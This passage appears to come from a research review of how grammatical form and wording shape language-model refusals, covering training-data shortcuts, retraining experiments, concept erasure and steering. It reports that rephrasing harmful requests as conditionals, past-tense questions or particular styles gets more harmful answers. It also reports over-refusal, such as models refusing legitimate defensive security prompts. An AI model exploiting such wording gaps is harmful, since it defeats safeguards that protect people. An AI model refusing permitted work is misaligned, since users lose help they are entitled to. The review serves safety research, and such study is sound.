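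A simple classifier could tell the three forms apart at every layer, with at most one error in 324 prompts. But swapping the last two positions of the prompt had almost no effect on the first word of the reply before about layer 25, and the effect levelled off only around layer 51. This is compatible with Klerings and colleagues' steering of an imperative feature at layer 5, because they changed every position in the prompt, and information about grammar may not reach the last two positions until much later.

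### Refusing by the content of the request

Whether a particular sensitivity to form is an error also depends on what should determine a refusal. One standard is that the decision should depend only on the content of the request, not on its wording or who asks. The best argument for this standard is that wording is easy to change and a model can't verify anything about its users. Dangerous instructions are just as useful to someone who asked for them in a conditional sentence. The standard is also simple to audit, because anyone can reword a request and check that the decision stays the same.

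For grammatical form, this standard implies a strict criterion that the refusal signal and the probability of refusal should be the same in every wording. A model may still treat two requests differently when the grammar changes what the user is asking for. For example, a question about the history of bread and a request for a recipe differ in content, and so do a slogan that makes a claim and one that only raises an issue.

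Someone still has to decide which content to refuse, and the decision can differ between products built on the same model. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) gives the example that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant should both answer factual questions about an election but may need different limits on political persuasion. Its test set has 1,539 pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in the requested intent. Training on similar pairs reduced refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A model can therefore learn a boundary within a topic. The intent in these pairs is visible in the requested task, such as explaining a policy or writing propaganda about it, so it is also part of the content.

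### Refusing by the user's likely intent

Another standard is what the user probably means to do with the answer. People judge one another this way, and it explains cases where judging by content works badly. A locksmith may teach a class how locks work, but should stop if a student announces a plan to rob a neighbour, even though the content of the lesson is the same.

On this standard, grammar is legitimate evidence if people with different purposes tend to use different forms. Bayes' rule says how much it should count:

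odds of harmful intent after seeing the form = odds before × (share of harmful users who use the form / share of other users who use it).

Suppose 20% of the people who make a certain request mean harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 10% of them and 15% of the others use a conditional, the likelihood ratio is 2/3, and the odds that someone who uses a conditional means harm are 1 to 6, or about 14%. That change would justify a different decision only in borderline cases. Evidence that anyone can fake also tends to lose its value once people know that it counts. If harmful users learn that conditionals work, and 60% of them start using the form, the ratio becomes 4 and the odds rise to even, so a conditional would then be a reason for suspicion.

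Models do seem to form a judgment of this kind. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of many conversations, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then trained two small linear maps. One compresses the model's activation into a vector describing the user, and the other writes that vector into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the maps until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. Researchers can both read and edit the resulting description.

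In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector's position along the line from adversarial to benign predicted whether the model refused each of 390 prompts, with an AUROC of 0.94. But the model inferred intent from the prompts themselves, so the correlation could arise only because harmful requests make their users look hostile. The researchers therefore kept harmful requests fixed and edited only the inferred intent. Shifting it towards benign lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size and a change in the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects.

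This is good evidence that something like perceived intent contributes to refusal, but the direction may not represent intent alone. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a hostile manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.91, so the direction may reflect a general impression of friendliness. In Llama, an edit changed the intended attribute in 78% of cases, but it also changed each of the other attributes in 37% on average. Comparing the direction with the known directions for harm and refusal would help to show what it represents. Measuring it in all eight grammatical forms of a request would show whether a conditional lowers refusal partly by making the user seem more benign.

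Models can draw the wrong conclusion even when users state their intent. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts that students wrote while defending computer systems in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as membership of the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when a task looked suspicious, so the researchers retested those prompts without the mentions, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

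Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to get around refusals. In Bayesian terms, the models may have used a ratio that fit adversarial prompts in training but not students in a competition. A developer who wants refusals to follow intent therefore has to know who will use the model and how they write.

### Judging the harm of the answer

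The third standard applies to the reply instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI adopted it for GPT-5. The paper's main argument against judging intent is that it makes safety depend on wording. In its example, two prompts request the same technical information, but one sounds slightly more malicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused that one and answered the other in full.

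Training by this method, called safe completion, gives each reply a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s.

For requests about wrongdoing, the safety score s depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might earn 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might earn the most, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

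A controlled comparison used two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automatic graders rated it slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts. GPT-5 showed a larger improvement over o3, but those two models also differ in many ways other than safety training.

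This standard is attractive for studying grammatical form because it counts a reply as a failure only if the reply contains something dangerous. A model can answer a past-tense question with a history, or a conditional one with a general discussion, without failing. The grading rubric treats a request for a historical description as potentially harmful if the description would also work as instructions. A model that refused one wording and gave a safe partial answer to another would be inconsistent but not unsafe. For example, when Klerings and colleagues weakened Gemma-2 2B's imperative feature, most of the commands the model stopped refusing got harmless replies, which would not count as failures.

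Wording still has some influence even when the answer is judged. The reward models receive the prompt as well as the reply, and the policy still requires a refusal when a user openly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The model must also determine how much detail to give, and its activations at that point still encode the form of the request. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and found that small changes in wording could change whether replies to ambiguous requests were safe. General answers to the original question were often unsafe too, because they could reveal a weak point even without giving a procedure. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task were unsafe much less often.

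Some later methods keep the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, but steers the replies towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If grammar affects where that boundary lies, such a method would leave the effect in place and change only what the user reads when the model refuses.

The three standards agree about some changes of wording and disagree about others.

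| Change of wording | Content | Likely intent | Harm of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command becomes a question or conditional that asks for the same steps | Same decision | Nearly the same decision | Same limit on detail |
| A request for instructions becomes a question about history | Decision may change | Decision may change | Depends on whether the history would work as instructions |
| A statement in a message becomes a question | Decision may change | Decision may change | Depends on how readers would take the message |
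| The writer then affirms the question | Same decision as for the statement | Same decision as for the statement | Same limit as for the statement |

The harmful replies to conditionals are therefore errors by the standards of content and output, and almost always by the standard of intent. The failures to refuse affirmed questions are errors by all three. The fall in refusals when a statement becomes a question may be justified, but determining whether it is requires judging what each reply contains, not just measuring the refusal rate.

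## How training data ties refusal to form

When a model refuses a harmful request phrased as a command but answers it phrased as a conditional, its training has failed to prevent an error. Base models seldom refuse anything, so the safety examples used in post-training are the natural place to look for the cause. These examples can end up sharing one grammatical form simply because of how the dataset was built. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bianchi and colleagues built a set that later studies have reused. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write the refusals. Training on this set gives a model many examples of refused commands and few, if any, of refused questions.

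### Why gradient descent keeps the cue

A model with only two inputs shows what can go wrong. Let c be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Let f be k for a command and −k for any other form, where k is how strongly the model represents form compared with harm. The model refuses with probability

p = σ(w_c c + w_f f),

where σ is the logistic curve. For each training example, gradient descent changes the weights by

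Δw_c = η (y − p) c and Δw_f = η (y − p) f,

where y is 1 if the target answer is a refusal and 0 if it is not, and η is a small step size. Suppose all the harmful training requests are commands and none of the harmless ones are. Then f = kc in every example, so w_f always changes k times as fast as w_c. If both weights start at zero, a harmful command gets the score (1 + k²) w_c and a harmful question gets (1 − k²) w_c. With k = 2, these are 5w_c and −3w_c, so the model refuses the command and answers the question. A model that used harm alone could fit the training examples just as well, but nothing in the loss favours it.

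Learning also slows down before anything corrects the model. For a refused prompt, p starts at 0.5, so the factor y − p is also 0.5. Once p reaches 0.99, the factor is 0.01 and each update is a fiftieth of its original size. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how, in neural networks generally, too little gradient remains to learn other features once one quickly learned feature classifies the examples correctly.

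Models probably learn to recognize harm more slowly than form, because harm depends on how the words of a request combine. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a similar difference in a small network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, which cannot be determined from either input alone, while a third input matches the label in almost every training example. They prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where this shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. Preliminary evidence suggests that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. A language model that did the same would refuse most harmful requests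 in any form, but would refuse commands more readily, as Gemma-2 2B does.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, report a similar sequence in the safety training of a reasoning model. During the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the reward rose quickly and the model's safety came to depend more on the chat template around the request. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to reliance on sensitive keywords. After step 100, the reward was near its maximum and little training signal remained. They infer the reliance on keywords from the rise in over-refusal, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for reliance on the template.

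Real post-training data is less extreme than the two-input example, because it contains plenty of harmless commands with ordinary answers. These teach a model not to refuse a request just because it is a command, but they don't teach it to refuse harmful questions. If the data contains no harmful questions, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful commands" produce the same loss. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) makes the corresponding point that training a model to reject malicious instructions doesn't penalise it for rejecting harmless look-alikes if the data contains none.

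### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Models can learn to rely on syntax in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are frequently repeated sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. The researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. Every template expressed only that two things were related, so the words did not indicate the subject area.

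The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples and tested whether the models could still complete the facts when the wording changed. Replacing words with antonyms or random words of the same part of speech changed the meaning but kept the syntax, while paraphrasing changed the syntax. The researchers also put facts into templates from other subject areas. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned versions.

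| Wording of the test prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Same template, antonyms | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Same template, random words | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase with different syntax | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Template from another subject area | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Antonyms hardly lowered accuracy, even though they changed the prompt's meaning. Random words lowered it a great deal, so the models needed more than the template. In the study's most memorable example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", so that example is not typical of these results.

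Using another subject's template lowered the 13B model's performance by 54 percentage points, while an unfamiliar paraphrase lowered it by only 10. Unfamiliar wording alone can't explain a difference that large. In the 1B model, however, the paraphrase lowered performance almost as much as the wrong template did.

The experiment's design made syntax useful to the models. The data has about two examples per subject on average, and all the templates mean the same thing, so the template was often the only clue to which fact was the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that models learn a syntactic cue when it is informative, but it doesn't show how often such cues are informative in ordinary training data.

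Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary data, using FlanV2, a large instruction-tuning collection built from fixed templates. When classifying the sentiment of tweets from prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate on templates that counted as familiar and 48% accurate on the rest. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. But a template counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly in its original wording. The model had already failed on the other templates, so we would expect lower accuracy on their reworded versions whatever the cause. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these tasks. In a safety case study, they found that learned links between syntax and subject can also weaken refusals.

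The study did not test a remedy, but Zewe reports in MIT News that the researchers hoped to try training data with more varied templates. Klerings and colleagues later ran an experiment of this kind on refusals, after counting the grammatical forms in three open post-training collections.

### The grammar of three post-training collections

The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question, and as active or passive. On 200 test prompts, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.999 for mood and 0.96 for voice. Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were active. The table shows the share of commands at each stage.

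| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Preference training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| Apertus | 59 | 81 | – |
| Tulu-3 | 73 | 82 | 60 |

Most prompts in every dataset are commands, but this alone doesn't explain why models refuse commands more readily. Most of these prompts are harmless and paired with ordinary answers, so the model usually learns to answer commands. The relevant cue is a difference in form between prompts paired with refusals and those paired with answers, which an overall count of commands can't show.

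In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety data mixes commands and questions more evenly than the rest of the training data, yet both families answer more harmful requests when the form changes. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the surplus of commands in the remaining data outweighs the balance in the safety data. The comparison between families doesn't obviously support this. Apertus has the smallest share of commands in its supervised fine-tuning data, but of the 16 models tested, its 8B version showed the largest increase in harmful compliance and Tulu-3 70B the smallest. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

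A simpler explanation is that the safety data lacks particular forms. Counting only commands and questions would not reveal this, because a dataset could have equal numbers of both and still contain no conditionals or noun phrases. A safety subset may also include harmless prompts with ordinary answers, so counts over the whole subset may not reflect the forms of the refused requests. Counting all eight forms among only the refused prompts would test both possibilities.

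The timing suggests that post-training ties refusal to grammatical form. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the gap in refusal between forms was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning then widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others, without a clear trend. Klerings and colleagues therefore ran their training experiment on the supervised stage.

### Retraining with mixed grammar

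They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in three separate runs on a tenth of Tulu-3's supervised data. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. One run had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data instead of the usual 10%, because supervised training alone tends to cause over-refusal. One of these two runs used safety requests phrased only as commands, and the other used versions of those requests that a larger Llama model had written in many grammatical forms. The rest of the data stayed the same.

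The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries.

| Form of the test request | No safety data | Safety data in commands only | Safety data in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalisation | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
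| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety training on commands carried over unevenly to other forms. Compared with no safety data, it removed all the harmful answers to commands, about four fifths of those to statements, between a third and a half of those to questions, and only 5 of 90 to conditionals. Training on mixed forms cut the rate of harmful answers to conditionals from 85% to 8%, but the rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%. The worst rate across all eight forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%, although the study's introduction gives 8% as the worst case.

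General abilities barely changed. The run with mixed forms scored 62.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.7% for the run with commands only. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 59.5%, compared with 56.9%. Its scores for following instructions and common-sense reasoning were higher by about a point or less.

### What the retraining proves about cause

The two runs with safety data differ only in the grammar of 1% of the training examples, yet their refusal rates for conditionals differ by 77 points. The grammar of safety data can therefore cause a large difference in refusal between forms. This experiment is stronger evidence than the corpus counts because the researchers changed the suspected cause and held the rest of the training constant.

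The model with no safety data already gave harmful answers to 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals. Adding safety data that contained only refused commands widened this gap from 52 points to 85. Some of the original gap may have nothing to do with refusal, since a reply counts as a harmful answer only if it is both compliant and harmful. A model might respond to a statement such as "I would like to know how gardeners prune a rose bush" with a friendly remark instead of instructions, which would lower the rate for statements even though the model hadn't refused. The base model may also have learned to refuse some requests from its pretraining text. Refusal rates for the untrained base model in all eight forms would help separate these explanations.

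The test also does not reproduce the conditions in the released models. Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 combine fairly balanced safety data with a surplus of commands elsewhere, and they do worst on conditionals. The retrained model also combined varied safety data with a surplus of commands, but it did worst on commands. If the surplus were the main cause in the released models, they should do worst on commands too. The most likely difference is that the retrained model was trained on refused conditionals and the released models were trained on too few, which agrees with the explanation that certain forms are missing.

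Klerings and colleagues attribute the rise for commands to the model seeing fewer refused commands while the rest of the data still rewarded it for following commands. A hypothetical training set illustrates how strong this effect could be. It has 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are safety examples spread evenly over eight forms. Among the ordinary prompts, 73% are commands and 0.1% are conditionals.

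| Form | Refused in training | Answered in training | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 125 | 72,270 | 0.2% |
| Conditional | 125 | 99 | 56% |

With this mixture, the conditional form itself would become a reason to refuse. The model could have replaced one grammatical shortcut with the opposite one, which would explain both the low rate for conditionals and the weakness on commands. Refusals of harmless conditionals would reveal this shortcut, but the comparison of the three runs covers only harmful requests and general abilities.

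The same Llama model wrote both the test requests and the mixed training data, following the same instructions, so some of the improvement may depend on how that model phrases a conditional. Testing on a form left out of training, or on requests written by people, would show how far the improvement generalises.

Paraphrasing the harmless data as well should prevent the opposite shortcut. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested a related idea with wording instead of grammar. During safety training, models can learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". One Llama-3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on harmful requests and about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Replacing the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests that kept the innocent parts of the harmful ones reduced this to 1%. However, harmful compliance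 rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark, and refusals of the harmless JBB requests fell only from 96% to 56%. Closely matched examples evidently reduce unnecessary refusals more per example than ordinary instructions do, but they don't remove the conflict between refusing too much and too little.

### Style learned from harmless data

A model can also become less safe in a particular style even when its training data contains nothing harmful. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style, such as requests for a list or a poem. Harmful compliance rose most when the test requests used the style of the training data. Adding more instructions without the style reduced the effect, and whether the style came at the beginning or end of the instruction made little difference. A style that always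 comes with an answer in training likely becomes a cue to answer, which is the reverse of the explanation for refused commands.

Training the model on requests for lists also made it comply more often with harmful list requests that had different wording. Compliance rose much less for harmful requests that shared the opening verb but weren't for lists. The model had learned something about the kind of reply the user wanted, not just particular words. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about grammatical mood, since all these styles concern the reply's format or register.

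Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds safety examples rewritten in the style of the fine-tuning data. Both remedies use the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues, and SafeStyle needs only 50 of them. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance after Llama was trained on 10,000 instructions in one style.

| Style of training and test requests | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
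|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching made almost no difference for lists but a large one for poems and legal documents. Ordinary replies in each style stayed about as good as with the other methods. When Xiao and colleagues trained on legal documents, harmful compliance averaged over all six styles fell by 1.5 points with matched safety examples and 0.9 with unmatched ones. Matching therefore helps mainly with the style the developer already knows about.

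### Stock refusals and over-refusal

The wording of the replies in safety examples can also encourage shortcuts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the replies in the safety examples. The table shows the percentage of prompts the models answered. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and sound dangerous, while the harmful ones come from MaliciousInstruct.

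| Replies in the safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Leaving out the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal, but harmful answers on this benchmark rose by 3 to 8 points compared with the usual combination of statement and rationale. On four tests with prompts designed to get past refusals, the two kinds of training gave nearly equal results (20% and 21% harmful answers in Llama). Kim and Kim's conclusion that safety stays comparable is fair, although the small rise in harmful answers means that reducing over-refusal this way may slightly weaken safety.

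Llama also answered more of the harmless prompts when the statement came last in the training replies (60%) than when it came first (39%). When every refusal begins with the same words, the first word of the reply determines whether the model refuses, and any cue that identifies the safety examples can reduce the loss there. Rationales vary with the request, so the model has to use the request's content to predict them.

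To find out which cues the models used, the researchers deleted words from harmless XSTest prompts and checked which deletions changed the first word of the reply most. They then sorted the influential words by hand for 79 prompts. After training on rationales alone, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 99% of cases. After training with the statement, they carried the meaning in 9% of cases, were risky-sounding words in 61%, and were words with little meaning in 30%.

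Openings other than apologies can also have this effect. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale lowered Llama's rate of answering harmless prompts from 71% to 44%. Replacing the single refusal statement with 15 different ones raised the rate from 39% to 55%, still below the rate without any statement. A fixed opening seems to cause much of the drop because it marks the safety examples as a separate class. But apologies also have an effect of their own in base models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the reply with an apology made a base model refuse both unsafe and safe requests.

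In another test, Kim and Kim added the statement only to refusals of requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, down from 88%, while its results for most other words hardly changed. The drop for "kill" was smaller, at 6 points, or three prompts out of 50. All these cues are words, and nobody has yet tested whether rationale-only training also makes refusals less sensitive to grammatical mood. Testing the same models on the eight grammatical forms would be a simple way to find out.

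### Cues that nobody has listed

Each of these remedies starts with a cue that someone has already identified. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that every dataset has some bias, so a perfectly balanced one is unrealistic, and they treat their retraining mainly as a test of the cause. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, is similarly limited because a developer must choose which changes of wording to include.

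Balancing known cues one at a time may not be enough either. Even if the refused requests are split evenly between commands and questions, and between formal and casual wording, a model can learn to refuse harmful requests only when they are formal commands. Ruling this out requires examples of every combination. Ten properties with two values each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and requests differ in far more than ten properties of grammar, register, length, vocabulary and language.

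Partial balancing can make a model worse. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of examples in which a small edit reverses the answer. Compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data, training only on edits that inserted a word or phrase raised accuracy on edits of that kind from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on edits that changed a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on more kinds of edit improved results on a new dataset. People had written the edited examples to remove shortcuts, but the examples also strengthened two existing shortcuts, one based on negation and the other on words that the two sentences shared. Safety data balanced for mood could similarly increase a model's reliance on vocabulary or length, and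 a test limited to the eight grammatical forms would not detect the change.

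## Whether steering can make refusal depend on content alone

Balancing the grammar of safety data helps only with the forms a developer thinks to include, and it requires retraining the model. Steering changes a trained model's activations while it runs, so in principle it could remove the effect of grammatical form on the decision to refuse. Researchers have used steering to raise and lower refusal, and to restore it in selected cases. But no published study appears to have shown that steering alone can make a model refuse harmful requests equally often in every grammatical form while still answering harmless ones.

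### Erasing the form direction

The most direct approach is to delete grammatical form from the activations. Suppose a direction f of length one separates commands from other forms and has a cosine of 0.6 with the refusal direction r, about the size that Xu and colleagues measured for questions (with the sign reversed). Removing the part of an activation h that lies along f changes its refusal signal to

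r · h − 0.6 (f · h) = r′ · h, where r′ = r − 0.6 f.

The vector r′ is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 times as long as the original refusal direction. Differences along f no longer affect the signal.

The loss of harm information can be more or less than one fifth, depending on how much harm overlaps with form. Let f = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), and let harm shift the activation by a vector of length 10.

| Direction of the harm vector | Rise in signal before erasure | Rise in signal after erasure |
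|---|---|---|
| At right angles to form: (0, 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Along the refusal direction: (6, 8) | 10 | 6.4 |
| Closer to form: (8, 6) | 9.6 | 4.8 |

In the first row, erasure leaves the harm signal unchanged. In the last row, it halves the signal, so a model that refuses when the signal rises by 7 would start answering.

### When form and harm are correlated

Some of the overlap can come from the prompts used to find the form direction. In the simple model from earlier sections, harm adds a vector a and the command form adds a vector b. The average command then differs from the average of the other forms by

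e = b + βa,

where β is the share of harmful prompts among the commands minus their share among the other forms. This mirrors the imbalance that puts grammar into the refusal direction. If 80% of the commands and 20% of the other prompts are harmful, e = b + 0.6a, and erasing e removes harm information along with form.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a better choice of direction can't avoid this conflict. LEACE, the standard erasure method, gives commands and other forms the same average activation, so every linear score has the same average for both. Now take a score that ignores form and gives 1 to harmful prompts and 0 to harmless ones. It averages 0.8 for the commands and 0.2 for the rest, which equal averages rule out. A score can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after erasure, but only if it treats the forms differently. If harmful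 prompts still score 1 point more than harmless ones within each form, commands must score 0.6 less:

| | Command | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Harmless | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Both columns now average 0.2, as LEACE requires. But a model with a refusal threshold of 0.5 would refuse harmful questions and answer harmful commands. Erasing form with unbalanced data could therefore reverse the original fault instead of removing it.

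He and colleagues measured this loss on medical images. They wanted to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube while keeping the information needed to diagnose a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. The two were strongly associated (β ≈ 0.77). LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube also became harder to detect than those without one, the same reversal as in the table.

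Their alternative, conditional erasure, equalises the averages separately for patients with and without the condition. For refusal, it would give harmful commands the same average activation as harmful requests in other forms, and likewise for harmless requests. Commands as a whole could then still differ from other prompts to the extent that a larger share of them is harmful. On the X-rays, conditional erasure kept the AUROC for the diagnosis at 0.865. When the diagnosis was already known, it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did (0.767 against 0.771).

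Conditional erasure's advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement was not significant by the researchers' test. If the harmful and harmless prompts have the same mix of forms, β is zero and this particular problem disappears. Researchers who already have all eight versions of every JBB-Behaviors request could therefore probably use ordinary LEACE. Conditional erasure would still help if the command form shifted harmful and harmless requests in different directions, because LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued property. Conditional erasure also needs enough examples of each combination. Few of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which made the erasure less reliable on new images.

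Another method, SPLINCE, erases the unwanted property while exactly preserving the difference in means for the wanted one. If it were used to erase form, it would leave the usual refusal direction unchanged, since that direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. He et al. show that SPLINCE does not escape the conflict, because with correlated data some linear trace of form must remain among the harmful prompts or among the harmless ones. Newly trained linear probes also performed almost identically after SPLINCE and LEACE. But those probes could adapt to the changed activations, which a language model's later layers cannot do, so keeping the harm signal in its original direction might matter more for refusal than it did for the images.

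All three methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. Suppose every question has the value 0 along some direction, while half the commands have −1 and half have +1. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe finds no difference, but the absolute value separates them perfectly. The MLP layers of a transformer can compute something close to an absolute value. In practice, after LEACE, linear classifiers could hardly detect the erased facial attributes in new images (AUROC 0.54 to 0.55), but small neural networks still detected them well (0.86 to 0.90).

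Even if a probe could not detect grammatical form better than chance, that would not prove that refusal had stopped depending on form. Researchers would have to erase grammatical mood from a chat model and count its refusals, which nobody appears to have done. They would also have to check that the model could still distinguish questions from commands, which it needs to do in ordinary conversation.

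### Adding a fixed correction

A smaller intervention leaves form in place and compensates for its effect on refusal. Xu and colleagues tried this for affirmed questions, the harmful statements rewritten as a question followed by "Yes." Their main experiment needed the original statement for each case, which a deployed model would not have. They therefore averaged the difference between the statement's activations and the affirmed question's over their 13 cases,

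m̄ = (1/13) Σ [z(Pᵢ) − z(QAᵢ)],

and added the same m̄ to the activations of new affirmed questions at layer 52. They tested it on 15 cases with new scenes, none of which the model refused without the correction.

| Added to the activations | Refusals restored (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Average of the whole difference | 11 |
| Average of the part along the question shift | 2 |
| Random directions of the same size as the whole difference | 2 at most |

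The correction also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless affirmed questions it had answered before. With samples this small, the true share of restored refusals could be anywhere from 45% to 92%, and the share of new false refusals from 1% to 25%. The researchers chose the harmless questions based on the model's earlier responses to them, so the false refusal rate is a rough check, not an estimate for ordinary use.

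The second row is surprising because, in the original 13 cases, that part alone had worked almost as well as the whole difference. One explanation is that the question shift differed from case to case, so averaging partly cancelled the shifts. The average of 13 equally long vectors at right angles to one another is only 1/√13 ≈ 28% as long as each of them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average's smaller size may have contributed to the result.

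Most of what transfers to new cases lies outside the part of the correction that the study identified with the question form. It could be a general push towards refusal. The study compared the correction with random directions but not with the plain refusal direction at matched strength, which would have tested this.

Even when it works, a fixed correction would make refusal more consistent without making the model much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the same amount to every conditional could raise refusal rates for conditionals to those for commands. Gemma-2 2B would then refuse all 100 harmful conditionals instead of 76, but also about 25 of the 100 harmless ones instead of 8. Applying the correction would also require identifying which prompts are conditionals.

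### What a stronger refusal signal costs

Developers could avoid identifying the form by increasing refusal for every prompt. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measured the drawbacks of this in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's sixth layer, collected the features that were active while the model refused one openly harmful request, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently on a sample of 250 prompts. They then fixed that feature at a high value. The table compares two of these values against no steering and against a written instruction to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

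| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

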